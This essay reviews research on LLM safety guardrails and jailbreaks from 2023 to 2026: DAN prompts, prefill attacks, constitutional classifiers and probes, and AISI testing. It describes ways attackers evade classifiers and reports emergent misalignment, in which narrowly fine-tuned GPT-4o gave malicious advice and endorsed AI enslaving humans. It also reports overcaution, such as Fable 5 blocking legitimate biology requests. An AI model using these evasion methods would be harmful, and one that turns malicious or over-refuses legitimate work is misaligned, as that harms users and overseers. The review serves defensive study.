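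He then swapped parts of the model's internal state between matched requests to see what refusal depends on. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. Refusal in OLMo seems to respond to a fairly narrow signal of harm and to ignore most of the moral information the model represents. This causal result comes from one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a similar test on Llama suggested that refusal there draws broadly on moral content.

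Marcus is half right. The word-matching account fails for these models, since the harmfulness signal tracks what a request is about even when the model's behaviour contradicts it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run such tests on the ChatGPT of February 2023, but Llama 2 came out only five months later. Marcus's suspicion that refusal is poorly connected to any moral understanding looks fairly well supported, at least for OLMo.

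A harmfulness signal is a usable concept in that it sorts new cases and affects what the model says about them. Moral agency requires much more, such as caring about the harm, acting for that reason, and continuing to do so under pressure. In the jailbreak results, models gave harmful answers even when the signal was active. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, so the model may have learned a set of related distinctions rather than a single idea of wrongness. These experiments also can't show that a model has no values, because they measure only representations and their effects, and people disagree about what else moral understanding would require.

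### When narrow training spreads

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Emergent Misalignment* that fits neither view well. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow task, writing code with security holes without telling the user. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. Such answers made up about 20% of its responses to a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same.

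This supports the view that good behaviour is fragile. A small, specialised dataset with no hateful or violent text undid part of OpenAI's work on a leading commercial model. But a system that relied on surface similarity should have learned only to write bad code. The spread of bad behaviour beyond code, and especially the security-class comparison, suggests that the model connects insecure code with something more general, like ill intent towards the user, and that training pushed the model towards it. If bad behaviour can generalise from narrow examples, good behaviour may too, which would help developers with limited data. But such broad generalisation also makes the effects of any further training hard to predict.

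In their forum post, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such spread happens because retraining acts on refusal signals that many kinds of request share. That may be right for models retrained to accept harmful requests, but it fits the insecure-code models less well, because Betley and colleagues found that these behaved differently from jailbroken models.

### Attempts to go deeper

InstructGPT's training never gave the model the rules its raters followed. OpenAI changed this with a method that Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deliberative Alignment*. A model first answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt and writes out its reasoning about them. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model on the best of this reasoning, so that it learns to recall them. During reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the rules then scores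 the answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But OpenAI was testing its own closed model, and o1 was already a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

Two projects from 2026 apply related ideas to small open models, where outsiders can inspect the defence. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to sort each request. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Requests that look harmless go to a "twin" of the model, retrained with Qi and colleagues' method, because attacks that start the answer for the model often fool the classifier. For uncertain requests, the original and the twin generate each token together, and the twin takes over whenever their probabilities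 diverge sharply. Despite its title, *SafeThinker* involves little written reasoning.

Starting Llama-3-8B's answer with 20 harmful tokens worked 78.8% of the time without the defence and 5.5% with it. The twin alone did better, at 0.6%, so most of this protection comes from the 2024 recipe. But elaborate fictional framings worked 6.6% of the time against the twin alone and never against the full system. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks like those of Wei and colleagues still worked 9.4% of the time, down from 43.2%. Fang and colleagues tested only English text and left attacks over several messages for later work. They acknowledge that a harmful request would escape the closer scrutiny if the classifier confidently labelled it harmless.

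Conversations are the subject of Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, who make use of shallowness instead of trying to cure it. If the first few tokens settle the rest of an answer, a developer can fill them with something better than a stock apology. Their model begins each reply by assessing what the user is after, then commits to a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and only then answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the decision in the last message matches the known nature of the conversation, so no person or second model has to judge the reply. (In another version a separate model does judge it, and the chatbot may also redirect the user.)

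Averaged over five sets of multi-message attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. On conversations written by human attackers, Llama reached only 58.5%. When the researchers kept the assessment but removed the explicit decision, the model did worse against human attackers than it had with no defence. Reflecting on a request apparently does little good unless the model also makes an explicit decision, which is relevant to any method that relies on written reasoning.

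The training made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Ma and colleagues call this "somewhat higher over-refusal", but on one test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, Qwen's refusals rose from 15.6% to 56.8%, and Llama's from 30.0% to 54.4%. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so nobody knows how the models would fare against someone who changes tactics after a refusal. The new protection was also not very deep. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then started the reply with harmful text anyway, Llama's safety declined gradually as the harmful text got longer. With enough of that text, the trained Qwen model did hardly better than the untrained one.

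## How hard are guardrails to break now?

Marcus predicted that OpenAI would patch published jailbreaks superficially and that people would soon find new ones. That describes 2023 well. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts behind them posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

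The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by wording, took five from each of the 11 largest groups, and tried them on six models with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Without a jailbreak, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions. The average jailbreak raised this to 68.5%, and the best one to 99.8%. The 41% overstates the danger, because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which the model mostly answered and few people would call dangerous. On hate speech, it answered 13.3% of questions without a jailbreak, 58.7% with the average jailbreak and 99.3% with the best.

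Five of the jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. OpenAI's June 2023 update to GPT-3.5 made almost no difference. The November update cut the average success rate to 10.3%, but the new version answered questions asked without a jailbreak as often as before, and it refused even simple arithmetic when a jailbreak prompt was attached. OpenAI had apparently added something that recognised the jailbreak prompts, which is the kind of superficial patch Marcus expected. When the researchers lightly reworded the prompts, the highest success rate rose from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%, depending on the method.

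In the same year Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

### Guardrails around the model

The main change since then is that developers rely much more on safeguard classifiers. These existed when Marcus wrote, but they were weak. Shen and colleagues tested three on GPT-3.5, and the best, OpenAI's own, lowered the average jailbreak's success rate by only 9 percentage points.

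*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger system, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may discuss, such as school chemistry, and what it may not, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results.

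One classifier reads the user's request, and a second reads the chatbot's answer as it appears. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This helps compensate for shallow alignment, because an attacker who gets past the opening refusal still has to get the rest of the answer past the classifier.

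Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total, and none of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

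An updated version was far more practical. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), automated jailbreaks on chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded Claude for a week in February 2025. The guardrails held for five days, then four entrants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The entrants had advantages a real attacker would lack, because an automated grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic fixed nothing during the week.

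Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure what each layer contributed, by replaying a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different versions of Claude. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a version with no safety training, 14% against the normal version, 2% once the researchers added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. (The first figure is low probably because red-teamers had changed the questions so much to get them through.)

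These results understate the effect of safety training, which appears to be almost zero, because the red-teamers were attacking a safety-trained model and wrote their prompts to get past its refusals. But they also wrote the prompts to get past the classifiers, which still stopped most of them.

### The second generation

The classifiers read the request and the answer separately, and further attacks exposed this as a weakness. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the request beside it. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who got through would often get worse help.

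Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with one that reads the answer in the light of the request. This was more secure but cost more to run, so they put a cheap "probe" in front of it. The probe takes the internal numbers that Claude has already computed for a token, $a_t$, and turns them into a probability of harm:

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a_t+b)}}$$

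Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off, and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a larger classifier. For that traffic it combines the two raw scores, before they become probabilities:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system combines scores from a probe and a classifier. If only one of them gives an exchange a suspicious score, that score has to be high for the system to block anything. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

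The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Safeguards | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
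| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the version with the probe, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none found a universal jailbreak. That version's refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic says the version adds roughly 1% to the computing needed.

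The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better security. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so luck could explain some of the improvement. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the version that used a small classifier followed by a larger one.

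The probe arguably belongs to both the added layers and the model. Anthropic trains it separately, but it works only because Claude's internal state differs between harmful and harmless exchanges, as do the internal states of the small open models that Zhao and colleagues examined. A developer can use a probe to act on that difference even when the model doesn't.

### What outside testers found

Those results all come from Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested systems from several companies. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it examined. An expert using a jailbreak that was already public needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model. The same task took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak on a model released six months later. That is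 about 40 times as long, though it compares only two models.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric". His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Protection on the best-defended topics is starting to look like the ordinary computer security that Alexander had forecast, while protection on the rest looks more like it did in 2023.

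Davies said that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand situations well enough to withhold harmful information. His team had not yet found this to be the main source of improvement. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test explained just under 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack ($R^2=0.097$, a correlation of about 0.3). More capable models did slightly better, but far less than 40 times better. Davies credits the large gains to companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers and extra training for robustness.

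This fits Anthropic's results and largely agrees with Marcus's argument. Models had become far more capable since 2023, but that alone had not made them refuse reliably. The model can still contribute to safety, though. Extra training for robustness changes the model itself, and the Institute lists OpenAI's deliberative alignment among the measures behind the progress. The Institute tested whole systems, so its results don't show how much each measure added.

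Davies also warned that attackers improve along with defenders. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

### Claude Fable 5

The best-known jailbreak of 2026 was minor, according to Anthropic, the model's developer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government put export controls on both, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

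Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the older Haiku 4.5. The company obviously had a stake in that conclusion. But the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the government's report at Anthropic's invitation and said she took no payment, also thought it described ordinary defensive work. (Simon Willison quotes her on his blog.)

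Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure would be more reassuring if it also covered reworded versions of the technique Amazon reported, since rewording defeated OpenAI's patch in November 2023. On 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it wrote that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

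Outside tests in June 2026 also found that guardrails had improved but could still be broken. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is probably too low. Testing against known jailbreaks also shows only how well a developer has fixed known weaknesses, which is easier than stopping new attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but not all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker also claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

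Some of this security inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Its biology safeguards were also too broad. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests they blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the biology requests blocked at launch were presumably legitimate.

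Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic evidently doesn't trust training alone to make the model safe for general use in those areas.

### The harms Marcus wrote about

Guardrails against the kinds of abuse and misinformation in Marcus's examples are probably much weaker than those against biological weapons. Davies did not break down his 10-minute figure by topic, so it is only indirect evidence about any one topic. But he described how a model can look robust in its developer's report, and then people post toxic output from it on Twitter soon after launch. The developer may have tested and defended against a narrow set of requests that did not cover the toxic text.

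Developers have some good reasons for this. The Institute suggests that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to safeguard. Hardly anyone needs help making a nerve agent, but novelists, historians and content moderators all have reasons to ask for hateful or false text, as Gaumond and Wittes found with their film scene.

The number of answers an attacker needs matters too. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which building a weapon takes many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. If there are ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all of them only 0.6% of the time:

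$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

A guardrail that sometimes fails can therefore still greatly hinder someone trying to make a weapon, but it does little against a propagandist, who can try again after a refusal and use any single answer that gets through.

Developers also judge jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker could already do. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools, however easy they are to use. The scale covers only cyberattacks, but by the same reasoning Marcus's screenshots would rate very low, because people can write vile text without a chatbot. He worried that chatbots would make such text almost free to produce, and what a single answer adds is a poor measure of that.

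### Open-weight models

A developer can run classifiers around a model only when the model is on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download them, run the model without the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals. The developer can't patch copies that people already have. In December 2025 the Institute reported much less progress in defending models with published weights, even in experimental work. Removing dangerous material from the training data showed some early promise, since a model can't reveal what it never learned, but the Institute did not yet know how well this works in practice.

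The Institute cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Guardrails on the best closed models therefore delay unguarded access to dangerous abilities. The Institute thinks this delay can be very valuable because governments and others can use it to prepare. But it applies only to abilities that open models still lack. One of the models that matched Fable 5's work in the Amazon case was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models.

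For hateful text there was hardly any delay. Databricks released Dolly, a small open model without RLHF, in April 2023, two months after Marcus's essay. Dolly's writing was much weaker than ChatGPT's, but it answered 89.3% of Shen and colleagues' hate speech questions without a jailbreak.
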